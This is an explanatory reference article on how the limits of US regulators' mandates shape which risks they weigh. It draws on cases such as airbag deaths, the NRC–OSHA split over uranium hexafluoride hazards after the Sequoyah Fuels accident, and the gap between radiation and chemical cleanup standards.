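# How the limits of a regulator's mandate shape which risks it reduces

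## What a regulator's mandate is and why its limits might matter

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes and enforces rules for private conduct, under powers given to it by a legislature. In the United States, Congress creates an agency by a statute that sets its mandate, meaning its goals and powers, and its jurisdiction, meaning the activities, substances, places or persons over which it may use those powers. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a carmaker to fit an airbag but cannot require a hospital to sterilise its instruments, because Congress gave it jurisdiction over motor vehicles and left hospitals to others.

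Dividing the work in this way lets each agency build up expertise, and often it has no drawback. A food regulator can safely ignore road deaths if its rules don't affect them. Problems arise when one decision affects two risks and the agency is responsible for only one of them. Sunstein (1996) gives an example in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*. Stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may make reactors safer, but they also make nuclear power more expensive, so utilities burn more coal, which causes acid rain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates acid rain but has no authority over reactor safety. The same problem can arise within a single nuclear site, where radiation and toxic chemicals fall under different laws.

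### How a legislature draws the boundary

There are at least five ways to draw boundaries between agencies, and *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives American examples of most of them. Some boundaries depend on the substance or product. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for nearly all food, but the Department of Agriculture is responsible for meat, poultry and processed eggs. Others depend on the activity, such as generating nuclear power, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates. Boundaries can also depend on place. President Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department is in charge of them in the sea.

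A regulator's mandate can be limited by whom the law protects. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects people at work, whereas the law on toxic waste sites mainly protects the people who live nearby. The two groups' interests can conflict, because cleaning up a site for its neighbours may expose the clean-up crew to injury. Finally, a mandate can be limited by the type of harm. EPA regulates a car's exhaust emissions, while NHTSA regulates its fuel economy and crash safety.

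Most mandates combine these limits, and the limits can change. In 2007, decades after Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court read the act as covering greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. A car's greenhouse emissions depend heavily on how much fuel it burns, so the ruling gave EPA a possible stake in fuel economy, which NHTSA already regulated.

Legislators also draw these boundaries mainly for reasons other than how risks interact. Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for why Congress splits authority among agencies. Committees fight to win a share for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may compromise by involving two agencies. If EPA alone would set vehicle standards stricter than they want, and NHTSA alone would set them looser, giving both a role may produce something in between. Some members may want several kinds of expertise, or may hope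 to make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. Much of the pattern is accidental, because many Congresses added new duties to old ones and produced an arrangement that nobody would now vote for.

Congress divides its work among committees, which helps to keep the pattern in place. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* describes how separate committees write the statutes that set each programme's purpose, rules and limits, and how they arrive at different standards of acceptable risk. Funding decisions are divided too. In 1997 the Clinton administration drew up a joint plan against water pollution, mainly for EPA and the Department of Agriculture, and asked for $568 million in increases to pay for it. Five appropriations subcommittees in each chamber were responsible for different parts of the plan, and each weighed its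 part against its other priorities. EPA's programmes got most of their increases but the Agriculture Department's did not, so the plan lost the coordination it was meant to provide.

### One airbag and several kinds of risk

An airbag has to inflate almost instantly and with enough force to cushion an adult, and that force can kill a small child. A rule that requires airbags therefore changes at least two risks. The risk that an adult dies in a crash is the *target risk*, which the rule's makers want to reduce. The danger to the child is a *countervailing risk*, which rises because of the measure against the target risk.

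*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites a 1997 NHTSA tally of the people airbags had saved and killed. Since their introduction in the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The ratio of lives saved to deaths was about 79 to 1 for driver-side airbags but only about 5 to 1 for passenger-side airbags.

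A measure can also bring an *ancillary benefit*, a fall in some risk other than its target. One remedy for the airbag deaths was to make children ride in the back. The back seat is safer even without airbags in the front, so the remedy also protects children in crashes where the airbag would not have hurt them. How a risk is classified depends on the measure. Airbag injury is a countervailing risk of the airbag rule but the target risk of the back-seat rule. Sunstein calls countervailing risks "ancillary risks", and Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls ancillary benefits "co-benefits".

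The example so far involves no boundary between agencies, because NHTSA is responsible for both adults and children. Suppose instead that Congress had made one agency responsible for adult occupants and another for children. Children's deaths would then be an *outside risk* for the adults' agency, a risk that its decisions affect but that the law assigns to another agency or to none. If Congress had assigned children to no agency, or had told an agency to protect them without giving it any power over their safety, there would be a *gap*, a risk that no agency has both the duty and the power to reduce. If both agencies could limit the airbag's force to protect children, there would be an *overlap*, a risk that two or more agencies may regulate.

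A countervailing risk can fall within a regulator's mandate. Airbags have killed children, for example, and those deaths fell within NHTSA's jurisdiction. If the agency was slow to act on them, the limits of its jurisdiction cannot be the reason. Many of the best-known stories of regulation gone wrong likewise show that an agency's rule did harm, but they are not evidence that the limits of its mandate contributed.

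### What an agency leaves out of its sums

*Optimisation* here means choosing the measure that minimises the sum of the harms and costs the agency counts, so anything it does not count has no effect on the choice. Suppose that 100 adults and 30 children die each year with a full-power airbag, and that 115 adults and 5 children die with a weaker one at the same price. The weaker bag is better when everybody is counted, with 120 deaths against 130. An agency that counts only adults will choose the full-power bag however many children die, without making any error in its arithmetic.

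Weakening an airbag saves some children but lets more adults die. Wiener contrasts this with a "smart" bag, which adjusts to the occupant and can protect both groups better. But somebody has to pay to develop it, and an agency that doesn't count harm to children has much less reason to ask for it. Leaving out some of the harm can therefore distort which options are available, as well as which one the agency chooses.

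No real agency optimises in full. The Congressional Research Service notes that most decisions are a yes or a no to one proposal. Tracing every side effect would also be foolish, and Wiener's own standard is to minimise the time and money spent studying side effects plus the harm from the mistakes that come from not studying them. Optimisation is used here as a yardstick for seeing what a narrow mandate might do.

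People who complain that agencies look after only the risks within their mandate may mean that agencies *ignore* other risks, that they *discount* them by giving the harm less weight than they would if it fell within their mandate, or that a *legal bar* stops officials from counting harm they would gladly count in full. These problems need different remedies. Amending the statute would remove a legal bar but do little for an agency that already has the authority and never uses it.

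A single decision will rarely show which of them is true. In the example of the divided car, suppose the adults' agency gives a child's death a weight *w*, from 0 for no weight to 1 for full weight. The full-power bag then scores 100 + 30*w* and the weaker bag 115 + 5*w*. The agency chooses the bag with the lower score, which is the full-power bag whenever *w* is below 0.6. An agency that counts a child as half an adult therefore makes the same choice as one that does not count children at all.

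An agency that ignores harm outside its mandate responds differently from one that discounts it when that harm grows. Suppose the full-power bag kills 60 children instead of 30, with nothing else changed. The agency that counts a child as half an adult now scores the full-power bag at 130 and the weaker one at 117.5, so it switches to the weaker one. The agency that ignores children does not change its choice. To tell the two apart in practice, we need a series of decisions in which the outside harm varies while the costs and the target risk stay about the same. No response to the outside harm suggests that the agency ignores it, while a response weaker than the agency's response to an equal harm within its mandate suggests discounting.

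A legal bar is harder to spot, because an agency under one makes the same choices as an agency that has never considered the matter. The best evidence is what happens after a court or legislature permits an agency to count an outside harm. If the agency's decisions shift soon afterwards, the law was probably holding it back; otherwise, the cause was probably something else. The written record can help a little by showing whether officials estimated the harm and then set it aside on legal advice, or never estimated it at all. But officials may also say they lack the authority because it is a convenient excuse. Sunstein believed that several of these problems existed together, and blamed both selective attention and organisation charts that split authority. He argued that courts should usually read statutes as letting agencies weigh such trade-offs, and that agencies should do so far more often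 than they did.

An agency can have good reasons not to analyze a risk outside its mandate. The risk may be too small to justify studying, or another agency may already be handling it. If the children's agency had put every child in the back seat, the adults' agency could choose the full-power airbag without neglecting children. A risk missing from an agency's analysis is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself show neglect.

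### Where the question came from

Doctors encountered the problem before regulators did. Wiener took the word "iatrogenic", meaning caused by the healer, from the study of patients injured by their treatment. He cites a review of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State in which 3.7% of hospital stays led to such an injury. In government, the early worry was about public works, and Wiener describes the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 as a response to the side effects of transport and electrification programmes.

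Around 1980 the worry spread to safety rules themselves. Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple published the article *Risks of Risk Decisions* that year, and Lester Lave's 1981 book *The Strategy of Social Regulation* catalogued the ways one risk trades against another. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, brought the subject to a wider public with *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Zubler's (1994) book note retells one of Breyer's cases, in which sewage disposal rules would save one life every five years but would also push operators towards burning the waste, causing two extra cancer deaths every year. Breyer wanted a small, insulated group of civil servants to set priorities across agencies. At his confirmation hearings, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee called him "presumptuous and elitist" for this proposal. Zubler accepted Breyer's diagnosis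 but complained that Breyer seemed not to see where such a group's authority should stop.

The field's most complete treatment is John Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), which introduced the terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk". They also asked why regulators neglect side effects, and narrow legal authority was one of several answers. Some of the supporting examples are less reliable than their fame suggests. Wiener declined to vouch for all of those he listed and thought some were exaggerated. For instance, the injury rate among clean-up crews overstates the harm of a clean-up, because those workers would have faced some risk in any other job. He also thought it almost certain that risk regulation had done more good than harm over three decades.

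A second body of work came from lawyers who began studying agencies together instead of one at a time. Authority is normally divided among agencies. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a count by Sean Farhang and Miranda Yaver (2016) in which the average law gave powers to almost three executive agencies. *The More the Merrier* (Biber 2012) describes the trade-off between combining tasks and dividing them. Giving several tasks to one agency makes coordination easier, but the tasks may interfere with each other and the benefits of specialisation may be lost. Splitting the tasks among agencies preserves specialisation but makes conflict between agencies more likely.

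Scholars disagree most sharply about overlapping mandates. Freeman and Rossi treat overlap partly as insurance, because a Coast Guard inspection may still catch a fault if the bureau in charge of offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), Buzbee argued nearly the opposite. He held that when many bodies could act on a problem, all of them may hold back, because none is likely to be blamed for inaction, and any that acts must share the credit and may see the others undo its work. On his account, overlap can leave a problem as neglected as a gap in authority would. Biber thought the answer would depend on the field, the agencies' internal cultures and whether their goals conflict, and that finding out would take much more empirical research than anyone had done.

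## How the law divides radiological from chemical hazards at nuclear sites

A worker at a uranium plant can face radiation, toxic gas and falls in a single shift. In the United States, different agencies regulate these hazards, and others may regulate what the plant releases into a nearby river. Congress began this arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and judges, presidents and the agencies have since changed it piece by piece.

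### The Atomic Energy Act and a heated river

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. According to Overy and Richardson (1995), in *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens*, the act gave the AEC exclusive power to regulate most man-made radioactive materials and some natural ones. The AEC had no authority over X-rays or indoor radon, a radioactive gas that comes from the soil. Its authority depended on the type of material, so two sources that delivered the same dose of radiation could fall under different regulators.

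In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies licensed by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The new act referred repeatedly to the "health and safety of the public" but defined neither health nor safety, so it was unclear whether the AEC had to consider any hazard besides radiation.

That argument went to court over the Vermont Yankee reactor. Its owners planned to build it on the Connecticut River, which borders New Hampshire, and to discharge heated cooling water into the river. At the licensing hearing in 1967, three states offered evidence that the heat would reduce the oxygen in the water, encourage foul-smelling algae and stop fish from reaching their spawning grounds. The AEC's licensing board refused to hear this evidence. On the last day of the hearing, the owners announced that they would add cooling towers, which the AEC's staff reviewed only for their effect on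 radiological safety.

In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the AEC. The judges conceded that the ordinary meaning of "health and safety" could cover some of the harm to the river, but concluded from the act's history that Congress had been thinking only of radiation. The AEC had always read its powers that way, and bills to make it regulate heat had failed. The judges ruled "with regret", because they saw a serious gap in the law.

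This may not have been a gap in the strict sense. The AEC pointed out that the states and a water pollution office in the Interior Department had jurisdiction over heated discharges. However, a U.S. Senate committee that held hearings on waste heat in the late 1960s found that state pollution agencies doubted whether they could make nuclear plants control it.

In 1946 a Senate committee, cited in the court's opinion, described the AEC's safety powers as covering explosions, radioactivity and "other harmful or toxic effects" of nuclear materials. Uranium is chemically toxic as well as radioactive, so this description is broader than the court's conclusion that Congress had confined the AEC to radiation hazards. The case was about warm water, so the judges did not need to decide who should regulate a poison that comes from uranium.

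Congress changed the law on heat almost at once. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC responded with rules under which it would not examine water quality itself, but would accept as final the responsible agency's certification that a plant met that agency's standards.

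The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected those rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). It reasoned that a certifying agency checks only whether the damage exceeds a limit, and does not weigh damage below the limit against the benefits of the plant. If the limit allowed a river to warm by 3 degrees and a proposed plant would warm it by 2.9, the agency would approve the plant with or without a cheap change to the outlet that would halve the warming. The court held that the AEC, which decides on the plant as a whole, must compare such options.

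The episode also suggests that a legal bar was at most part of the reason the AEC had neglected environmental harm. Before 1970 the AEC had maintained that it had no authority over such harm. Once it had the authority, it took eleven months to issue its rules. Those rules barred non-radiological environmental issues from any hearing announced before March 1971, and after that its hearing boards would consider such issues only if somebody raised them. The AEC cited the need for an orderly transition and a shortage of electricity, but the judges saw "a rather thoroughgoing reluctance" to comply. The AEC chose not to appeal and rewrote the rules. However, the judges were reviewing procedural rules, which cannot show how much weight the AEC would have given the warming of a river in an actual licensing decision.

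Congress partly undid the court's ruling in 1972. Its amendments to the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, now usually called the Clean Water Act, stopped licensing agencies from using the environmental policy act to reconsider water pollution limits or impose their own. An agency could still weigh the remaining damage when deciding whether to approve a plant. Vermont had been unable to get its evidence heard in 1967, but EPA later approved the state's programme for issuing its own discharge permits, according to an NRC document on Vermont Yankee.

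### Radioactive releases outside the plant

President Nixon created EPA in 1970 through a reorganisation plan that also gave it the AEC's authority to set environmental standards for radioactive materials. EPA would set general limits for the environment outside a site's boundary, while the AEC would continue to license the sites and enforce the limits. EPA also took over pesticide regulation, and under later statutes on air, drinking water and toxic waste it regulated both radioactive and chemical causes of cancer. Overy and Richardson describe how it then had to set radiation standards consistent with its chemical ones.

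Four years later Congress abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing civilian plants, and the Department of Energy (DOE) eventually inherited the weapons and research sites.

The 1972 water pollution law seemed to give EPA direct control over radioactive discharges as well. It banned releasing any "pollutant" into navigable waters without a permit, and it listed "radioactive materials" as pollutants. Colorado residents and organisations sued to make EPA regulate releases from two plants, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Train v. Colorado Pub. Interest Research Group* (1976) identifies as the Fort St. Vrain power station and the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. EPA said it had no authority to do so. The appeals court disagreed, relying mainly on what it took to be the plain meaning of the law's words, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's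 *High Court Concludes Water Act Was Not Intended to Affect Nuclear Regulatory* (2011).

In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent. The Atomic Energy Act covers three classes of material. Source material is mainly uranium and thorium ore and the metals extracted from it, special nuclear material is plutonium and enriched uranium, and byproduct material then meant mainly material that reactors make radioactive. The Court concluded from the water law's legislative history that Congress had not meant to transfer regulation of any of these to EPA. The water law's term "radioactive materials" still covered substances outside the three classes, such as radium.

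One outlet pipe can therefore have two regulators. The plant needs a permit under the water law to discharge heat and any chemicals used to kill algae in the cooling system, while the NRC regulates the radioactive material in the same water.

In both the New Hampshire and the Colorado cases, the agency argued for less jurisdiction than its opponents wanted to give it. This fits better with Buzbee's view that a regulator may hold back when others could act than with the idea that agencies always seek more jurisdiction. However, both agencies also had respectable legal arguments, and both won.

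### Four kinds of hazard to workers

Workers come under another set of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates most private workplaces under a 1970 statute. Its section 4(b)(1) makes OSHA give way wherever another federal agency *exercises* authority over a working condition, as OSHA's *Department of Energy (DOE) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)* explains. Under this wording, an agency that holds a power but never uses it does not displace OSHA.

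This meant that OSHA and the NRC had to work out which dangers the NRC was covering at civilian nuclear sites. They did so in OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1988) and revised their answer in OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2013). Both versions list four kinds of hazard. The examples in the middle column are illustrative.

| Hazard | Example at a uranium plant | Agency |
|---|---|---|
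| Radiation from radioactive materials | A radiation dose from inhaled uranium dust | NRC |
| Chemical harm produced by radioactive materials | Acid gas from a leaking uranium compound | NRC |
| Plant conditions that threaten the safety of radioactive materials | A fire next to a uranium store | NRC |
| Other industrial hazards | A fall, an electric shock or exposure to beryllium | OSHA |

The NRC regulates some chemical hazards as well as radiation. It covers a toxic gas that comes from a radioactive material, while OSHA normally covers the same gas from an ordinary storage tank. Either agency can regulate a fire hazard, depending on what the fire might reach.

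The 2013 revision slightly changed the fourth category, from conditions that "do not affect the safety of" licensed radioactive materials, the 1988 wording, to hazards that "do not involve the use of" those materials. If a sealed drum of uranium crushes a worker's foot, the accident involves licensed material but releases nothing, so it fits the older wording better. OSHA would probably still take the case, because section 4(b)(1) leaves OSHA responsible for whatever other agencies do not regulate.

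Most of the time the agencies inspect separately. NRC (2022) sets out in its inspection manual what its inspectors must do on seeing a non-radiological hazard:

1. The inspector tells the plant's management about the hazard in person. If an employee reported it, the inspector withholds that employee's name.
2. The inspector records it on Form 760, the "Non-Radiological Hazards Data Sheet", and sends a signed copy to the NRC regional office's contact for OSHA.
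3. The contact decides whether to inform OSHA. The grounds for doing so include a serious hazard that the company has not corrected, a pattern of ignoring safety concerns, and strong media or public interest.

Inspectors must not judge whether the hazard breaks OSHA's rules. They also need not return to check on it unless it affects radiological safety.

An NRC inspector who sees an unguarded walkway can therefore warn the company but cannot order a repair or impose a fine. OSHA can do both, but its inspectors may seldom visit. Under the 1988 agreement, they normally inspected nuclear power plants only after an accident, a death, a referral or a complaint. The agencies justified this by the plants' industrial safety record. If that record is as good as they believed, few visits may be enough. But OSHA will learn of a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone or prompted a complaint mainly from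 NRC employees, for whom reporting such hazards is a secondary duty.

The written duty to refer has also become narrower. An earlier manual, NRC (2004), provided for a separate liaison officer for chemical safety at nuclear fuel plants and required staff to contact OSHA about every item on a data sheet. The 2022 manual leaves more to the regional contact's judgment. The agreement behind these instructions is not legally enforceable, so an injured worker could not sue either agency for failing to follow it.

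### Uranium hexafluoride and the Sequoyah Fuels accident

Uranium hexafluoride shows why the second category exists. It is a compound of uranium and fluorine that enrichment plants use because it turns into a gas at moderate temperatures. When it meets water, including moisture in the air, it reacts:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

Each kilogram of uranium hexafluoride that reacts with water produces about 0.23 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride and 0.87 kilograms of uranyl fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride burns the skin and lungs and can kill within hours. Uranyl fluoride dissolves easily in the body, where the uranium can damage the kidneys. It is also radioactive, but when the uranium is unenriched, the chemical harm from a large leak is usually more urgent.

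On 4 January 1986 such a leak killed a worker at the Sequoyah Fuels plant near Gore, Oklahoma, which converted uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride. Workers had filled a cylinder beyond its safe limit of 27,560 pounds (about 12.5 tonnes) and then heated it. The compound expanded as it melted and burst the cylinder. The NRC's investigation concluded that the worker died from inhaling hydrogen fluoride. A cylinder filled only to the limit could produce about 2.8 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride if all its contents reacted.

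It was less clear which agency was responsible for the gas. The NRC had licensed the plant, and the 1946 description of "toxic effects" supported its authority over a poison produced by uranium. But its rules for this kind of plant centred on radiation and contained no general requirement to analyse chemical accidents. OSHA regulated toxic gases in ordinary factories, but under section 4(b)(1) its authority at this plant depended on whether the NRC was exercising authority there. The two agencies then followed general guidelines written for their regional offices. The 1988 agreement replaced those guidelines and assigned chemical hazards of this kind to the NRC. It also committed both agencies to use their "best efforts" to jointly assess about 20 fuel and materials plants every five years. The 2013 agreement dropped that target and allows joint inspections when resources are available.

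The immediate causes of the death were an overfilled cylinder and the decision to heat it, and a clearer agreement between two agencies might not have prevented either. The NRC also had its own reason to prevent the accident, since a burst cylinder releases uranium as well as acid. But its narrower focus could still have affected how much precaution it required. Unenriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, so an agency that considered only radiation would expect little harm from a leak and would find expensive safeguards hard to justify. The same safeguards would look far more worthwhile if the agency also counted the harm from the acid.

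In 2000 the NRC added chemical hazards to its Part 70 rules for many nuclear fuel plants. These plants must carry out an *integrated safety analysis*, in which they identify possible accidents, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and specify the equipment and procedures that will prevent it or limit its effects. The analysis covers chemical exposures as well as radiation doses. Accidents that could cause a very high radiation dose must be "highly unlikely", and so must accidents in which chemicals from licensed material could endanger a worker's life.

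The rule still covers only part of the production process. It applies to toxic substances that come from licensed nuclear material or are mixed with it, and its definition gives hydrogen fluoride from uranium hexafluoride as an example. It excludes a chemical before the plant adds it to the nuclear material and after the plant separates it. A tank of hydrogen fluoride that has not yet entered the process is therefore outside the definition, although a leak from it would be just as poisonous. The NRC can still require precautions if the leak might endanger nuclear material, for example by driving operators away from their controls. If the leak threatens only the people nearby, it falls to OSHA and EPA, which have their own rules for large stores of the chemical. The tank is still regulated, but the plant has to answer to different agencies for the same substance.

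Part 70 also applies only to plants that handle enriched uranium or plutonium. The NRC had licensed Sequoyah Fuels under Part 40, which covers unenriched uranium, so the new chemical requirements would not have applied to the plant where the worker died.

Congress gave the agencies overlapping authority over two other plants that handled uranium hexafluoride in bulk, the enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Piketon, Ohio. When it transferred their operation to a government corporation in 1992, it applied OSHA's statute to the corporation despite section 4(b)(1). Under OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1996), both agencies would apply their standards wherever radiological and other hazards occurred together. They agreed to resolve conflicting requirements promptly and to consult each other before imposing penalties, so that the company would not pay twice for the same incident.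 Two agencies could therefore be responsible for a chemical reaction at an enrichment plant that only one would oversee at a fuel plant.

### Indian Point and the Department of Energy's land

Federal law leaves states little authority over radiological hazards at nuclear sites, as a ruling on the Indian Point plant confirmed. The plant, on the Hudson River north of New York City, closed in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling it, planned to release treated water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very hard to remove from water. New York responded in 2023 by banning the discharge of radioactive substances into the Hudson during the dismantling of a nuclear plant. Holtec sued, and in September 2025 a federal district judge ruled that the Atomic Energy Act overrode the state's law.

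New York defended the ban as protecting the riverside economy. The argument had some basis, because in 1983 the Supreme Court allowed California to halt construction of new reactors for economic reasons. But the New York law singled out discharges because they were radioactive, and it directly restricted how the company could dispose of them. The judge held that this intruded on radiological safety, which Congress had reserved to the federal government. New York can regulate the heat and ordinary chemicals in a nuclear plant's discharge through water permits, but under this ruling it cannot ban the tritium.

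The 2026 change concerns workers on land owned by DOE. At its weapons and research sites, DOE, rather than OSHA, regulates the safety of its contractors' employees, generally using OSHA's standards with some additional requirements. DOE has now leased parts of four sites, or granted rights to use them, for private energy projects. Its contractors will not run these projects, and DOE will not regulate the safety of the people working on them.

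OSHA's *Addendum to the Memorandum of Understanding with the Department of Energy* (2026), published on 17 April, records that OSHA takes over responsibility for private-sector workers on the parcels at the Idaho National Laboratory. State agencies with OSHA-approved programmes take over responsibility for workers on the parcels at Hanford in Washington, the Nevada National Security Site and Savannah River in South Carolina. A contractor's employee and a private company's employee may now do the same job on neighbouring pieces of DOE land under different safety regulators.

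The transfer does not cover the radioactive work that DOE still controls elsewhere on these sites, which remains subject to DOE's limits on public exposure. The procedure that DOE and OSHA agreed on in 2000 also allows a transfer only where no worker is likely to receive a radiation dose of 25 millirem or more a year from DOE's sources. Natural background radiation, excluding indoor radon, averages about 100 millirem a year. DOE expects doses on all the parcels to stay below the 25 millirem threshold. A parcel where it expected doses to reach that threshold would not qualify for transfer under this procedure, even if the work there had nothing to do with radiation.

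## How radiation and chemical regulators came to accept different levels of risk

When a nuclear plant licensed by the NRC closes, the NRC decides how much contamination can stay in the soil. EPA decides this for sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The NRC will release land for any use if the remaining radioactivity gives people no more than 25 millirem a year and the owner has cut the dose further wherever that is reasonable. EPA aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, whether radiation or a chemical causes the cancer. A dose of 25 millirem a year carries several times the risk at the top of EPA's range.

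*Chemical and Radiation Environmental Risk Management* (Tran, Locke and Burke, *Risk Analysis*, 2000) traces the difference in accepted risk to separate statutes and separately run programmes. It calls the radiation method "top down" because it sets an upper limit on dose and works downwards, and the chemical method "bottom up" because it starts from a very small risk.

### Starting from a limit and starting from a goal

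The radiation method comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental body of experts founded in 1928. Most countries base their radiation rules on its advice. Overy and Richardson summarise its 1990 recommendations, which set three tests for any activity that adds to people's exposure:

1. *Justification.* The activity must bring enough benefit, to the people exposed or to society, to outweigh the harm from its radiation.
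2. *Optimisation.* The operator must keep doses from each source as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. This is the rule known as ALARA.
3. *Limitation.* No member of the public should receive more than 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year from all such activities combined.

In the United States, Congress, the president and the courts decide whether the country should have nuclear power at all. The agencies that regulate radiation do not usually carry out the first test.

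The second test is a narrow form of the optimisation described at the start of this reference. In its simplest version, a regulator looks for the level of protection that minimises

*C* + *αS*

where *C* is the cost of protection, *S* is the total radiation dose to everyone exposed, and *α* is the money value placed on avoiding one unit of dose. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and prevents 400 units of dose, each valued at $5,000. The filter is worth fitting, because it prevents $2 million of harm. Now suppose that cleaning the filter exposes workers to a toxic solvent, and that this harm is worth $1.5 million. The filter does more harm than good overall, but the formula still favours it, because *S* contains only radiation. A regulator could bring the solvent in under "economic and social factors", but nothing in the arithmetic forces anyone to look for it.

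The ICRP does allow for the side effects of protective measures in emergencies and in the clean-up of old contamination. It sets no individual dose limit in these situations because a measure such as a forced evacuation can do more harm than the radiation, as happened after the Fukushima accident.

Chemical regulation in the United States started from a near-ban on carcinogens. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which prohibited any pesticide residue in processed food if the substance caused cancer in people or animals. Regulators later accepted small remaining risks and had to decide how small. In 1987 a federal court told EPA to judge which risks from air pollutants were acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA surveyed everyday dangers and found lifetime risks ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It chose 1 in 10,000 as roughly the highest risk any individual should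 bear from a source of benzene or airborne radioactivity. It then tried to bring as many people as possible down to 1 in 1 million, and considered cost only at this second step.

Superfund uses the same two numbers. Staff start from a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and may accept up to about 1 in 10,000 if, for example, instruments cannot reliably detect the contaminant at lower levels or no available technology can remove it.

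Both methods therefore take account of cost, but they lead to different results when regulators don't balance cost against risk carefully. A radiation regulator then ends up allowing doses near the limit, while a chemical regulator ends up allowing risks near 1 in 10,000.

### What 25 millirem a year means as a risk

To convert a yearly dose into a lifetime risk, one multiplies it by the years of exposure and then by the risk per unit of dose. A 1999 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which EPA quotes on its website, describes the NRC's usual assumptions as 70 years of exposure and a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. For the ICRP's limit of 100 millirem, or 0.001 sievert, a year:

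0.001 × 70 × 0.05 = 0.0035

Overy and Richardson put the risk from 100 millirem at 3 in 1,000. The NRC's 25 millirem is a quarter of that dose, so the risk scales to 7.5 in 10,000.

Other assumptions give somewhat different answers. *Chemical and Radiation Environmental Risk Management at the Crossroads* (Tran, Grossman and colleagues, 2001), a set of case studies for the Environmental Law Institute, uses a higher EPA estimate of the risk per millirem. A 2002 report by a committee of federal agencies put the risk of getting cancer, fatal or not, at 8% per sievert. EPA normally assumes that someone lives on a contaminated site for 30 years.

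| Assumptions | Lifetime risk from 25 millirem a year |
|---|---|
| One quarter of Overy and Richardson's figure for 100 millirem | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| The NRC's usual method (fatal cancers, 70 years) | about 9 in 10,000 |
| Tran and colleagues' method (70 years) | about 13 in 10,000 |
| The 2002 committee's factor (all cancers) with EPA's 30 years | 6 in 10,000 |

All four results lie above EPA's range, by a factor of 6 to 13 at its upper end.

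If a site's soil contained both uranium and a cancer-causing solvent, and the owner did no more than meet the limit for each, the radiation would leave a risk of 7.5 in 10,000 and the solvent a risk of 1 in 10,000. Halving the solvent would lower the combined risk by 0.5 in 10,000. Removing one-fifteenth of the uranium would do the same, perhaps for much less money. An agency responsible for only one of the contaminants has little reason to compare these options.

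The accepted risk can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In 1977 EPA limited the whole-body dose from nuclear power plants and most fuel plants to 25 millirem a year, and it estimated the risk at 3 in 10,000 or less. By 1995 scientists had revised their view of radiation's risks, and Overy and Richardson put the risk from the same dose at 9 in 10,000, though the limit had not changed. An agency that fixes a level of risk instead of a dose has to revise the dose limit whenever the risk estimate changes.

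EPA's own tolerance for risk has depended heavily on the statute it was applying and on what was feasible, so the dispute was not simply one agency against another. EPA wrote the 1977 standard under the Atomic Energy Act, which set no conditions on how to choose a standard, and it arrived at 25 millirem by weighing the total harm to the population against the cost of controls. Under Superfund, EPA refuses to treat the NRC's 25 millirem as protective. Its advice on indoor radon is even more permissive than the 1977 standard. It recommends action at 4 picocuries per litre of air because most houses can readily be brought below that level but many would be hard to bring much lower. Overy and Richardson equate that level to an average lifetime risk of about 1 in 100.

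### Whether the gap is real

Overy and Richardson, both EPA officials, thought it misleading to compare the ICRP's 3 in 1,000 with EPA's 1 in 10,000. The ICRP's figure is a ceiling on a person's dose from all regulated sources together, whereas EPA's usually applies to a single source. The ICRP also recommends a lower ceiling for each source, called a constraint, and optimisation below it. EPA's standards for individual sources therefore fit the ICRP's scheme quite well.

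This is a good answer for the 100 millirem limit but a weaker one for the NRC's 25 millirem limit, which already applies to a single site. To close that gap, ALARA would have to bring doses well below 25 millirem in practice, but Overy and Richardson give no figures for the doses it achieved.

The 1999 decommissioning plan for the Sequoyah Fuels plant in Oklahoma set a soil cleanup goal for each radioactive material below the concentration that would produce 25 millirem a year. Tran and colleagues report that the site used an ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") approach. The goal for uranium was 35 picocuries per gram instead of 110, for thorium-230 it was 5 instead of 12, and for radium-226 it was 1 instead of 1.8. By simple proportion, soil containing only one of these materials at its goal would give about 8 millirem a year for uranium, 10 for thorium-230 or 14 for radium-226. Where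 all three occurred together, the plan capped the total at 25 millirem a year.

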